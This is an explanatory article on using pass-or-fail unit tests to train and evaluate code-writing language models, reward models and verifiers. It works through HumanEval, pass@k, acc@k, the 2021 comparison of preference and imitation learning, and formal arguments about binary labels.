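# Pass-or-fail coding tasks as tests of reward models, preference learning and imitation learning

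## What a pass-or-fail coding task is and what it is used to test

A pass-or-fail coding task pairs a programming problem with a set of automatic tests. A language model, an AI system that produces text, writes a program to solve the problem. A computer then runs the program against the tests and marks it as a pass if it gets every test right and a fail otherwise. No person has to read the code, so researchers can easily mark very large numbers of programs.

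Few other tasks for language models come with a check like this. Whether a summary is clear or a reply is tactful is a matter of judgement, so researchers usually ask people to compare two answers and choose the better one. Much of the work on training language models to behave as people want relies on such comparisons. Pass and fail marks from coding tasks can replace some of them. Researchers use these marks to train models and to test whether a training method or a scoring model works. What they can conclude depends on how good the tests are and how closely the marks resemble people's judgements of which answer is better.

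### Unit tests and the levels of passing

A unit test is a short check that runs a program on a given input and compares the result with the expected one. A program is functionally correct if it does what its specification requires. A few tests cannot show this for every possible input, so in practice researchers call a program functionally correct when it passes all the tests they have.

A program can fail in several ways. *CodeJudge-Eval* (2024), a benchmark of how well models judge code, classifies failures using the names from programming contests. A compilation error is a syntax error found before the program runs, and the name applies even to Python, which has no real compilation step. A runtime error is a crash during the run. In this benchmark, a program exceeds the time limit if it needs more than two seconds for a single test. A program may also finish and give the right output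 on the visible tests, which are the examples in the problem statement, but give a wrong output on hidden tests that the model never saw.

Take the task "return the largest number in a non-empty list", and four Python programs for it:

```python
def A(xs):
    return max(xs)

def B(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best

def C(xs):
    ys = list(xs)
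    for i in range(len(ys)):
        for j in range(len(ys) - 1):
            if ys[j] > ys[j + 1]:
                ys[j], ys[j + 1] = ys[j + 1], ys[j]
    return ys[-1]

def D(xs):
    return find_largest(xs)
```

A uses Python's built-in function. B starts from 0 and keeps any larger value it meets, so it returns 0 when every number in the list is negative. C sorts the whole list by hand and returns the last item, which is correct but slow. D calls a function that nobody has defined. Suppose the problem statement shows one example and the graders hold back one more test:

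| Program | Parses | Runs without error | Visible test: [1, 2, 3] gives 3 | Hidden test: [-4, -2, -9] gives -2 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | right | right | pass |
| B | yes | yes | right | wrong (returns 0) | fail |
| C | yes | yes | right | right | pass |
| D | yes | no | crashes | crashes | fail |

Three of the four programs run, and two are correct. Running without error is a much weaker standard than correctness because it puts no condition on the output. A function that returned 0 for every list would meet it. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on 83 contest problems with the official test suites. The most common failure was code that compiled and ran but gave a wrong answer. When the models first wrote out a plan in words, fewer programs tended to crash or fail to compile, but the average share of problems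 solved barely changed (23.2% without the plan, 23.1% with it).

Some training set-ups still use the lower standard when nothing better is available. In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a program earns the full reward for passing all unit tests, or just for compiling if there are no tests. Under the second rule, B would earn the same reward as A, and so would D if the check were only for valid Python syntax.

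Visible tests help much more. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used them to filter programs for APPS, a collection of contest-style problems whose descriptions include three worked examples. A single program from their model, Codex, solved 4.14% of the introductory problems. When they generated 1,000 programs per problem and chose only among those that got the three examples right, the figure rose to 22.78%, close to the 25.02% of problems for which any of the 1,000 was correct. The filter did less well on the interview-level problems, reaching 2.64% out of a possible 3.70%.

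Programs like C can fail because of time limits. C's sort makes about n² comparisons for a list of n numbers, so it is quick on three numbers but far too slow on a million. If the tests included long lists and set a two-second limit, C would fail even though its answers would eventually be right. This is common in practice. Chen and colleagues counted 3.70% of the same interview-level problems as solved within 1,000 attempts, and 7.94% when they included programs whose only fault was running out of time. In the examples that follow, the lists are short and C passes.

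*RLTF* (2023), which presents a method for training models on test results, uses a coarser scheme of Error, Failure and Pass. It describes a program that passes as usable "without further modification". That is too strong, because B would also have passed if the graders had left out the list of negative numbers. Some tests check nothing at all. For example, *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), a paper on tests written by language models, reports a tool whose placeholder output asserts only that true is true, so any program passes.

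### HumanEval and the end of text similarity

Before 2021, researchers mostly graded machine-written code by comparing its text with a reference solution. The usual measure was BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts share. Chen and colleagues objected that a problem has an enormous number of correct solutions, most of which look nothing like the reference. They proposed running the code against tests instead, because human developers also judge code that way, and released a dataset for this.

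HumanEval consists of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. For each problem, the model gets the first line of a function and a short description, often with examples, and has to write the rest. The researchers wrote every problem by hand because their model, Codex, had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, where solutions to older problem sets were easy to find. They ran its programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because code of unknown quality can damage the machine it runs on. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-3, a general language model without special training on code, solved none.

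The largest-number task is itself a HumanEval problem, number 35 in the dataset that OpenAI published. The reference solution there is a loop almost identical to B, except that it starts from the first item of the list instead of from 0. A text comparison would therefore rate B, which is wrong, as a near-perfect match, and would rate A, which is right, as a poor one. (B also passes both of HumanEval's own tests for the problem, since each list contains a positive number. Such a false pass, a wrong program that gets through because the tests are too weak, is the main hazard of the newer method.)

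Chen and colleagues found the same confusion when they compared BLEU scores for Codex's correct and incorrect programs on four randomly chosen problems. The two distributions overlapped heavily. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (2024) reports that text-based scores follow test results closely on average, with a correlation of 0.92 for CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code, but the scores of individual correct and incorrect programs again overlapped considerably. A missing colon, for example, barely changes the text of a Python program but stops it from running. Text similarity may therefore serve for rough comparisons of averages, but it cannot judge individual programs, as training and reward-model tests require. *MATCH* (2025), which proposes a learned alternative, still lists this failure to capture functional correctness as the basic fault of text-based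 metrics.

HumanEval is now mainly of historical interest for comparing models, though its scoring method has lasted better than its problems. Klu's *humaneval benchmark*, a vendor's guide, describes it as saturated for leading models as of October 2026, with developers reporting results on harder sets such as LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench.

### Counting successes: pass@k

Language models produce different programs on different attempts, so a score has to state how many attempts it allows. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. One could estimate it by drawing k programs per problem and looking for a pass, but the result would vary a lot from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues drew a larger number n for each problem (200 in their case), counted the c programs that passed, and computed

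$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

which they then averaged over all problems. The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to choose k programs from the n. The top is the number of ways to choose k programs that all fail.

For the four programs, n = 4 and c = 2, since A and C pass. With k = 2 there are six possible pairs, and only B with D contains no correct program, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or 5/6. Pass@1 is 1/2, and pass@3 is 1 because any three of the programs include A or C. Estimating pass@2 from the single-attempt rate, as 1 − (1 − 1/2)², gives 3/4, which is too low because the formula allows B or D to be drawn twice. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased in general.

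A high pass@k benefits a user only if someone can pick a correct program out of the k, which nobody can do automatically in ordinary use, where there are no tests. A version of Codex with further training on correct functions produced at least one passing program for 77.5% of HumanEval problems when it generated 100 programs per problem. When the researchers instead chose one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token (a word or piece of a word), the chosen program passed for 44.5% of the problems. Keeping the answer that a scorer ranks highest among k is called best-of-k selection, and a better scorer could close some of that gap.

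### The training methods

Researchers call the language model that writes the answers the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies this to code by treating each token the model writes as an action and giving the reward after the program is finished and the tests have run.

Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce good examples. For language models, this usually means supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model to make each next token of a good answer more probable. Of the four programs, imitation learning would use A and C and discard B and D.

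Preference learning uses the bad answers as well. Its data are pairs in which one answer is marked better than the other, and the marks may come from people or from tests. In the most common version, the pairs first go into training a reward model, which reads an answer and gives it a number, higher for better. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, who call it a preference model, trained theirs to make this loss small for each pair:

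$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

Here r is an answer's score. If the two scores are equal, the loss is about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the good answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so they have no fixed zero and no built-in threshold between pass and fail. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting policy.

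Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the policy itself can supply the scores. To score an answer, DPO divides the probability that the policy now gives the answer by the probability that the starting model gave it, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by a constant. Putting these scores into the same loss makes it possible to train the policy directly on the pairs. Given the pair A and B, DPO makes A more probable relative to B than it was at the start. DPO is appealing partly because a reliable reward model is hard to train and a poor one can do great damage to the policy that learns from it, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

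### Labels that tie and judgements that rank

A and C both pass, so they get the same pass-or-fail label, but a programmer would probably prefer A, which is shorter, faster and easier to check. Askell and colleagues call a problem binary discrimination if its data have only two possible labels and no order within either class, and ranked preference modelling if answers lie on a scale with many levels. They treat code as an example of both, because whether it passes tests is binary, "but code quality seems like a continuum". Their experiments suggest that the difference affects how much preference learning improves on imitation learning.

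A pass-or-fail mark doesn't rank two programs that both pass or both fail. Four programs make six pairs, but the marks give only four usable ones (A over B, A over D, C over B and C over D). A person could also rank A against C, which both pass, and B against D, which both fail.

Scoring the test results more finely recovers part of this. Le and colleagues gave a program −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed any test and +1.0 if it passed them all, which places B above D. *MA-RLHF* (2024) rewards the share of tests passed, so B, which passes one of its two tests, would get 0.35 instead of −0.3. Partial credit can help train a policy that rarely passes every test, but B is still wrong, and Chen and colleagues declined to report the share of tests passed as a measure of success. Neither scheme separates A from C, which both pass every test and get 1.0.

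*Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) discusses this kind of tie, in which two solutions both earn the full reward. It proposes a critic, a second model that scores code, in the hope that this model will learn to detect differences in quality. But the critic trains on the same test rewards, so no single label ranks A above C. It would have to learn the difference indirectly, from many problems on which slow or clumsy code happened to fail.

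### Three uses of the mark

Researchers put the same mark to work in three places, and a percentage means something different in each.

The mark can be used in training to select programs for imitation, to label the better program in a pair, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, as in the work of Le and colleagues. The model then learns from any errors in the tests. For example, a policy that earns full reward for B learns that starting from 0 is acceptable.

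Pass-or-fail results can also be used to score a trained policy, as in HumanEval. A score of 50% means that half of the policy's programs passed. Two policies trained in quite different ways can have the same score, so the score doesn't show how a policy gained its ability.

The third use is to evaluate a reward model or another automatic judge. The judge scores or classifies programs without running them, and researchers compare its judgments with the test results. *CodeJudge-Eval* does this for language models that have to predict the verdict a program would receive, and Askell and colleagues made the same comparison for preference models that they had also trained on pass-or-fail results. A common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the scorer puts the better answer above the worse one. Suppose A and C pass the tests, B and D fail, and a reward model gives A a score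 of 2, B a score of 1, C a score of 0.5 and D a score of −1. It orders three of the four pass-fail pairs correctly but ranks B above C, so its pairwise accuracy is 75%. Best-of-4 selection would still return A, a correct program. If the model had scored A at 0.8 instead, its accuracy would drop to 50% and best-of-4 would return B. Swapping the scores of A and C would change neither the accuracy nor whether the selected program passes, because the tests don't rank one working program above another.

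## The 2021 experiment comparing preference and imitation learning on code

Preference learning takes more work than imitation learning because it needs bad answers as well as good ones, and usually a second model to score them. Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to know when this extra work improves results, and by how much. They compared the two methods on nine datasets. Six, including code, were binary, meaning an answer is either right or wrong. The other three were ranked, meaning answers can be better or worse by degrees. Preference learning did much better than imitation on the ranked datasets, but the two typically performed about equally on the binary ones.

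The idea that preference learning adds little when the labels are pass or fail comes from this result.

### The programs and the pairs

The researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions that came with tests and split them into a training set and a test set. They deleted the body of each function and kept the first line and the description. Code-writing models of several sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each generated eight new versions of each function. The researchers ran the tests and paired programs that passed with programs that failed for the same function.

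Askell and colleagues used only model-written programs in these pairs. They left out the original human-written functions, which were a ready supply of correct code, because human and model code can differ in ways unrelated to correctness, such as naming and comments. If every correct program were human-written and every incorrect one model-written, a preference model could get most pairs right by recognising who wrote each program.

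A function yields a pair only if at least one of its eight versions passes and at least one fails. If each version passes independently with probability p, the chance of this is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

which is 99% when p is one half but only 34% when p is one in twenty. The pairs therefore lean towards functions that the model sometimes got right, and hard functions contribute few of them. Imitation has a related problem, since it needs at least one passing version to copy.

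### Two ways to score a program

The preference model trains on each pair with the pairwise loss introduced earlier, where r is a program's score. The loss pushes the good program's score up and the bad program's score down. It pushes harder the more the score gap favors the bad program, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. The push is half its maximum when the scores are equal, 12% of the maximum when the good program leads by two points, and 88% when it trails by two.

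Askell and colleagues used this pairwise loss for both the binary and the ranked data to keep the comparison uniform, though they noted that it was not the most natural choice for two classes. The obvious alternative is to show the model one program at a time and have it predict pass or fail. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) tries both kinds of loss for code verifiers, which are models trained to judge correctness. It hypothesises that the pairwise loss is easier to optimise because a verifier used for ranking only has to get the relative scores right. If so, the 2021 choice would not have put preference learning at a disadvantage.

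The imitation model trains on the passing programs alone. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{imit}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where x is the first line and description of the function, and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the program. The researchers masked the tokens of x, meaning that they left them out of the sum, so the model learns to write the program and not the question.

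An imitation model doesn't produce a separate score, so the researchers ranked programs by the average of these log-probabilities, dividing the total by the number of tokens T. Without the division, long programs would rank lower just for being long. Suppose a model gives every token a probability of 0.8. The logarithm of 0.8 is about −0.22, so a ten-token program totals −2.2 and a sixty-token program −13.4, but both average −0.22. Of the four programs for finding the largest number in a list, D (which crashes) is much shorter than C (which sorts by hand and works), so ranking by totals would tend to favour D.

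Averaging also makes a single mistake count for little. B's only mistake is starting from 0 instead of from the first item of the list. Suppose an imitation model gives that token a probability of 0.05, in a program of thirty tokens, when a correct token would have got 0.9. The mistake lowers the average log-probability by only about 0.1, which a few unusual variable names could easily outweigh. A preference model can learn to take off a large amount for a single wrong token. It is also trained on failing programs, unlike the imitation model. One would therefore expect it to be better at picking out working code.

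Both methods use the tests to choose their examples, so what the experiment measures is the value of also showing the model the failures.

### The top-ranked program out of k

For each function in the test set, the researchers generated 100 new programs and ranked them with each method. They then calculated the success rate of best-of-k selection, called acc@k, which is the probability that the highest-ranked of k randomly chosen programs is correct.

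As with pass@k, one can count the possible draws instead of sampling them. Number the n programs from 1 (ranked best) to n (ranked worst), and let c_i be 1 if program i is correct and 0 if it is not. Program i is the best of a draw only if the other k − 1 all come from the n − i programs below it. So

$$\text{acc@}k = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1} \binom{n-i}{k-1}\, c_i$$

and the result is then averaged over all functions.

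If a ranker orders four programs A, B, C, D from best to worst, and only A and C are correct, then the higher-ranked program is correct in four of the six possible pairs. These are the three pairs that include A, plus the pair of C and D, so acc@2 is 2/3. Random choice would give 1/2. A perfect ranker would put C above B and reach 5/6, which is also the pass@2 of these four programs. In general, pass@k is the acc@k of a ranker that never puts an incorrect program above a correct one.

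For this ranking, acc@k rises with k, from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and 1. If the ranker orders the programs B, A, C, D, the values are 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0. Drawing more programs now hurts accuracy, because a larger draw is more likely to include B, which the ranker always picks.

Pairwise accuracy can be high despite this kind of error. If a ranker orders 100 programs, 50 of them correct, and its only mistake is to put one wrong program first, it still orders 98% of the pass-fail pairs correctly. Its acc@10 is about 90%, because 10% of random samples of 10 programs include that program, and its acc@100 is zero.

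### The results

The table lists the nine data sets and the broad outcome on each kind. In LAMBADA, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. The five ethics sets contain short everyday scenarios, and in four of them the model has to judge, for example, whether an action was wrong or an excuse was reasonable. In HellaSwag, the model has to find the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

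| Data set | What the scorer should prefer | Labels | Preference learning compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | a program that passes over one that fails | binary | about level |
| LAMBADA | the right last word over a wrong one | binary | about level |
| Ethics: commonsense morality, justice, deontology, virtue | the right verdict on a scenario over the wrong one | binary | about level |
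| Learn to Summarize | the summary that people preferred | ranked | much better |
| HellaSwag | the real continuation over a model-written one | ranked | much better |
| Ethics: utilitarianism | the pleasanter of two scenarios | ranked | much better |

On the ranked sets, preference learning's advantage also often grew with model size, while on the binary sets the two methods usually improved with size at about the same rate.

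Some of the preference models' curves on code rose and then fell as k increased, as in the example with B on top. Askell and colleagues regarded this as a failure of robustness, because a larger set of programs was more likely to include a wrong one that the model scored too highly. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on other tasks but reported no code result at that size, so it is unknown whether the two methods would have stayed level for their largest model.

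The curves across sizes don't isolate how much a larger ranker helps on code, because each ranker was trained on and ranked programs from generators of its own size. A larger ranker therefore also had better programs to choose from and different mistakes to detect. Comparisons between methods at the same size are still fair.

### How much the binary sets have in common

Six binary results look like stronger evidence than one, but in four of them the two methods were almost bound to agree. For the ethics sets that ask for a verdict, the imitation model trained on the verdict alone and not on the text of the scenario. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, each a single token, and the model gives them the raw scores z_good and z_bad before turning them into probabilities. Once it has learned that no other word is a sensible answer, its imitation loss is very nearly

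$$-\log \frac{e^{z_{\text{good}}}}{e^{z_{\text{good}}} + e^{z_{\text{bad}}}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,z_{\text{bad}} - z_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

This is the preference loss with z in place of r. Making the right verdict more probable makes the wrong one less probable, so a model trained only on right verdicts still learns which ones are wrong. The same applies more loosely to LAMBADA, where the answer is a single word but many wrong words are possible.

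Code is different because a program has many tokens and there are countless other programs, so making A more probable doesn't necessarily make B less probable. The preference model could have learned something from failing programs that the imitation model had no direct way to learn. The code result is therefore the most informative of the six binary results.

The ranked sets had the opposite problem, because imitation was poorly suited to some of them. To learn utilitarianism by imitation, a model trains on the text of the more pleasant scenarios and then judges a new scenario by how probable its text is. But a story about finding a lost dog is not necessarily more probable than one about losing a dog. A preference model can learn about pleasantness directly, so its wide lead is unsurprising.

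A preference model could do well on HellaSwag by spotting machine-written text, because models wrote all of the wrong continuations and none of the right ones. Askell and colleagues took care to remove this shortcut from the code data. HellaSwag is also an odd example of a ranked task, because each question has one right answer and several wrong ones. The summaries are the clearest example of the three, because people compared them in pairs and the better summary of a post may be only slightly better.

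### Binary labels in pre-training

The same researchers got the opposite result when they used preference data earlier in training. They added a stage, preference model pre-training, between ordinary language training and the final training on a small set of comparisons. Its data came from public sources with built-in signs of quality, including votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit. The aim was for the final stage to need fewer expensive human comparisons.

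The researchers tried two versions of this stage. In the ranked version, the model learned to score the better of two texts above the worse. In the binary version, they attached a "good" or "bad" flag to each text and trained the model to prefer the correct flag, so it never had to compare one text with the other. If text X was better than text Y, the model learned to score "good: X" above "bad: X", and "bad: Y" above "good: Y".

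The binary version transferred better than the ranked version. After final training on 500 pairs, models first trained with the binary version were about 5 points more accurate. With 5,000 pairs, the lead shrank to about 2 points, as expected if the final data gradually make up for a worse start.

Askell and colleagues suggested that a ranking teaches a model a definite order, which it must unlearn if the final task ranks things differently. For example, votes on a website may favour a witty answer over a thorough one, while the final task favours the thorough one. A model trained on flags learns to recognise quality without learning an order for texts that carry no flag. They tested this idea in a small experiment on artificial symbols, where they chose the order used in pre-training and then reversed it, and the result fitted their explanation.

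None of this contradicts the earlier finding. The code experiment tests whether failures add anything to successes when a model is trained and tested on the same task, while the pre-training experiment compares how well different formats prepare a model for a different task. "Binary" also has a different meaning in each, since the flags in the pre-training experiment came from data that was originally ranked. The code result therefore doesn't show that two-class labels are poor training data in general.

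*WorldPM* (2025) later trained preference models on much more Stack Exchange data and evaluated them on twelve test sets. Performance on tests of subjective judgement showed no trend with scale, partly because some of those tests favour a particular style and larger models became more neutral about style. The 2021 advantage on ranked data may therefore not extend to every task where people rank the answers.

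### A strong baseline in Codex

A few months before the Anthropic experiment, Chen and colleagues had shown that average log-probability is a useful way to choose among programs. Their fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems when it generated one program for each, and 44.5% when it generated 100 and the program with the highest average log-probability was chosen.

The gain from ranking is larger than it appears from these figures. Chen and colleagues drew the 100 programs at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most probable tokens, and 0.8 gives variety, but a single program drawn at that setting passed only 32.2% of the time. The 37.7% probably comes from temperature 0, their best setting for a single attempt, at which the model always takes the most probable token. Ranking thus added about 12 points to a random choice from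 the same 100 programs, but only about 7 to the 37.7%.

Ranking programs by total log-probability, without dividing by length, could do slightly worse than picking at random. The researchers also trained a model to write descriptions of code, and ranked programs by how well it could recover the original problem statement from them. This beat random choice but not ranking by average log-probability. Ranking by the average still fell 33 points short of the 77.5% that a perfect choice would have reached, so a better ranker would have had plenty of room to improve. If Anthropic's code data were at all similar, a performance ceiling does not explain why preference and imitation learning performed about the same.

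### Verifiers in mathematics

The result on code looked odd next to one from the same year on another task with right and wrong answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school mathematics problems with written solutions. They fine-tuned a model on the 7,500 training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer. A verifier then learned to predict these labels. (As with code, the labels contain errors, because faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right number.)

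For each new problem, the verifier chose the solution it scored highest out of 100. With the full training set, a verifier and generator of 6 billion parameters each did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that wrote one solution. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that this helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. The labels here are binary, much like those for code, yet learning from the wrong answers seemed to help a great deal.

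The mathematics verifiers shared one weakness with the code models. Their results improved as the number of solutions rose to 400, then began to decline. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

Askell and colleagues offered two possible reasons for the difference between the two studies: their own imitation baseline may have been stronger, and the studies used different amounts of data. They tested neither reason, but other results give some indication of how much of the difference each could explain.

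### Whether a stronger baseline explains the difference

The two experiments used different baselines. Cobbe and colleagues compared the best of 100 solutions, as chosen by the verifier, with a single solution from the fine-tuned model at temperature 0, so their figures combine the benefit of 100 attempts with the benefit of the verifier. In the Anthropic experiment, the imitation model also chose from 100 programs.

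Codex's results give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Choosing the best of 100 attempts by log-probability, instead of making a single attempt, added about 7 points. Increasing the original Codex from 300 million to 12 billion parameters added about 16. If mathematics behaved the same way, a fairer baseline would remove perhaps half of the verifiers' advantage. The tasks and models are too different for this to be more than a guess, but these numbers suggest that the stronger baseline is a real part of the explanation and probably not all of it.

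Log-probability is not always a strong baseline, though. Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, trained rankers to predict from the text of a program whether it would pass, and in some versions how it would fail. They tried them on 600 problems from APPS with a small generator of 125 million parameters:

| How the program is chosen | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
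| At random | 1.4% |
| By the generator's own probability | 1.0% |
| By a ranker trained on pass or fail only | 4.2% |
| By a ranker trained on types of wrong output | 6.5% |

Here, ranking programs by the generator's own probabilities did slightly worse than choosing at random, and a ranker that had been trained on failures did about four times as well. The way the researchers computed the probabilities may explain part of this gap, given what Chen and colleagues found about totals and averages. A generator that is right only about once in seventy attempts also gives poor estimates of which of its programs are correct. The last two rows show that pass-or-fail labels left out useful information, since more detailed labels for the same programs produced a better ranker.

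The results differ with a stronger generator. Inala and colleagues used one of their rankers on Codex programs for HumanEval and raised the share of problems solved from 26.3% to 32.3%. That 6-point gain is smaller than the average of about 9 points that Chen and colleagues got for Codex from log-probability alone. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because the ranker had trained on a different set of problems and the teams used different versions of Codex. But the smaller gain is consistent with the Anthropic result that imitation is hard to beat when the imitating model is good.

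Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, provide a more recent comparison, with the same kind of pairwise loss and the same formula for acc@k (which they call Best-of-k). They did not test log-probability. Their simple baseline was a majority vote, which picks the program that the generator wrote most often after standardising the layout. Like log-probability, it relies on the generator's own habits and needs no examples of failure. The figures are for choosing among 64 programs:

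| Problems | Majority vote | Reward model, 1.5 billion parameters | Running all the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming contests) | 2.6% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| GSM8K, with solutions written as programs | 83.3% | 87.1% | 98.0% |
| MBPP (basic Python exercises) | 66.4% | 69.7% | 90.0% |
| HumanEval | 84.2% | 81.4% | 96.0% |

The reward model more than doubled the baseline's score on the hardest problems, but on HumanEval it did worse than a vote. The absence of HumanEval from its training data, which came from CodeContests and GSM8K, can't fully explain this, because MBPP was also absent and the reward model did better there. On GSM8K, where Cobbe and colleagues had reported a large benefit, its advantage over a baseline that also used many samples was about 4 points. The generator was far better than the models of 2021, which left less room for any ranker to improve the results.

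Together, these studies suggest that learning from failures helps most when the generator is usually wrong, because its most typical program is then usually wrong too. As the generator improves, the probability it assigns to a program becomes a better guide to correctness, though it can be unreliable for kinds of code that were rare in training. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) reports that ranking by probability works poorly for Verilog, a chip-design language much rarer in training data than Python. Conditions in the 2021 experiment were good for the imitation baseline, because the models had been trained on a great deal of Python and were writing ordinary Python functions.

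### Whether the amount of data explains it

The effect of data is harder to work out because it could be in either direction. Cobbe and colleagues varied the size of their training set and found that verifiers gave no benefit when it was small. They thought the verifiers were memorising the right answers before they could learn what correct reasoning looks like. With more problems, the verifiers overtook fine-tuning, and larger verifiers needed fewer problems to do so.

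The code experiment drew on about 500,000 functions, compared with 7,500 mathematics problems. If verifiers gain more from extra data than imitation does, as this evidence suggests, preference learning should have performed much better than imitation learning on code.

The explanation could still hold for two reasons. First, imitation may also have gained from the larger set, and perhaps gained more. In the mathematics study, fine-tuning had only one written solution to copy for each of 7,500 problems. The code models could copy correct programs for a very large number of functions, and those programs came from models like themselves. Second, the number of attempts at each problem may be what matters to a verifier. The mathematics study used 100 attempts per problem, while the code experiment used only eight from each model. If one attempt in twenty succeeds, 100 attempts will include both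 a success and a failure 99% of the time, compared with 34% for eight. The mathematics verifiers could therefore learn from hard problems that the code experiment mostly had to leave out.

The verifiers also differed. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs to predict correctness after every token. This eventually worked better than a single prediction at the end, which soon began to overfit. It also helped to keep training the verifier to write solutions while it learned to judge them. The code models gave each whole program one score. These differences, rather than data or baselines, could explain some of the gap. Separating these explanations would require training both methods on growing amounts of the same code, varying the number of attempts per function, and letting both choose from the same programs.

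### What else differed between the binary and ranked tasks

Askell and colleagues drew a general contrast between binary and ranked data, and there are formal reasons to think that a model can learn more from a ranking than from a pass mark. But their experiment can't establish that this difference explains the results. The ranked tasks were about summaries, everyday events and pleasant experiences, while the main binary task was about code. The datasets also differed in origin, size and the source of wrong answers. Imitation suited some tasks much better than others, as the ethics sets show. Any of these differences could produce a gap between the two methods on one group of tasks and none on the other.

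A cleaner test would label the same programs for each function twice, once as pass or fail and once on a finer scale that also counted speed and clarity, and train both kinds of model on each set of labels. A and C would tie under the pass-or-fail labels, but A would rank higher on the finer scale. If preference learning outperformed imitation learning only with the finer labels, the likely cause would be the number of levels. The 2021 experiment did not include such a comparison.

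The experiment also tested only ranking, without training a policy by reinforcement learning. The researchers expected that a preference model which ranked answers better would also lead to a better policy, which is plausible but not guaranteed. Ranking selects from 100 programs the generator has already written, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing the generator to produce whatever scores well. If the reward model overrates programs like B, the policy will learn to write more of them. Two rankers with the same acc@100 could therefore produce quite different policies, and the falling curves are a reason to worry about the preference model in particular. The experiment doesn't cover DPO either, which appeared two years later and which researchers have since compared directly with supervised fine-tuning on code.

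## Formal arguments about what a pass-or-fail label can teach

In the 2021 experiment, preference learning and imitation performed about equally well on code, but the experiment couldn't show that binary labels were the reason. Some formal arguments suggest that failing programs add little when labels are binary, while others suggest that a learned scorer should help however many levels the labels have.

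### Counting the informative pairs

Suppose c of n programs for a problem pass. Each passing program forms a usable pair with each failing one, which gives

$$c\,(n-c)$$

usable pairs out of n(n − 1)/2. For the four programs for finding the largest number, that is 4 out of 6, which leaves two ties.

A strict ranking would make every pair of programs usable, but pass-or-fail marks make a pair usable only when one program passes and the other fails. If each program passes independently with probability p, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 but only 9.5% when p is 0.95. In the latter case, about 90% of pairs contain two passing programs. A policy that has become good at a set of problems can therefore learn little more from the marks, even if a programmer could still rank most of its programs.

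Even the usable pairs contain less information than their number suggests. If four of eight programs pass, there are 16 pairs of one pass and one fail, but all 16 follow from eight pass-or-fail labels, which carry at most 8 bits. Eight programs can be ranked in 40,320 different orders, so a strict ranking can carry up to about 15 bits. For 100 programs, the limits are 100 bits for the labels and about 525 bits for a ranking. However, much of the extra detail in a real ranking may be noise or personal taste.

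### Imitation with only correct examples

Askell and colleagues pointed out that a model trained by imitation on a ranked task must either copy only the best answers, which discards most of the data, or copy more answers and learn to write mediocre ones. Pass-or-fail tasks avoid this tradeoff because every passing program gets full marks.

A result from Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, makes part of this precise. They compare a trained policy with the source of its examples, such as a human programmer. If every example is correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's success rate falls short of the source's by at most

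$$\frac{6 \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

where m is the number of examples and |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose from. If some examples are less than the best possible, the general guarantee is only the square root of this expression. Cutting the guaranteed shortfall from 10% to 1% then takes 100 times as many examples instead of 10 times. The source also sets the standard, so a policy that copies average summaries has a guarantee only of becoming about average.

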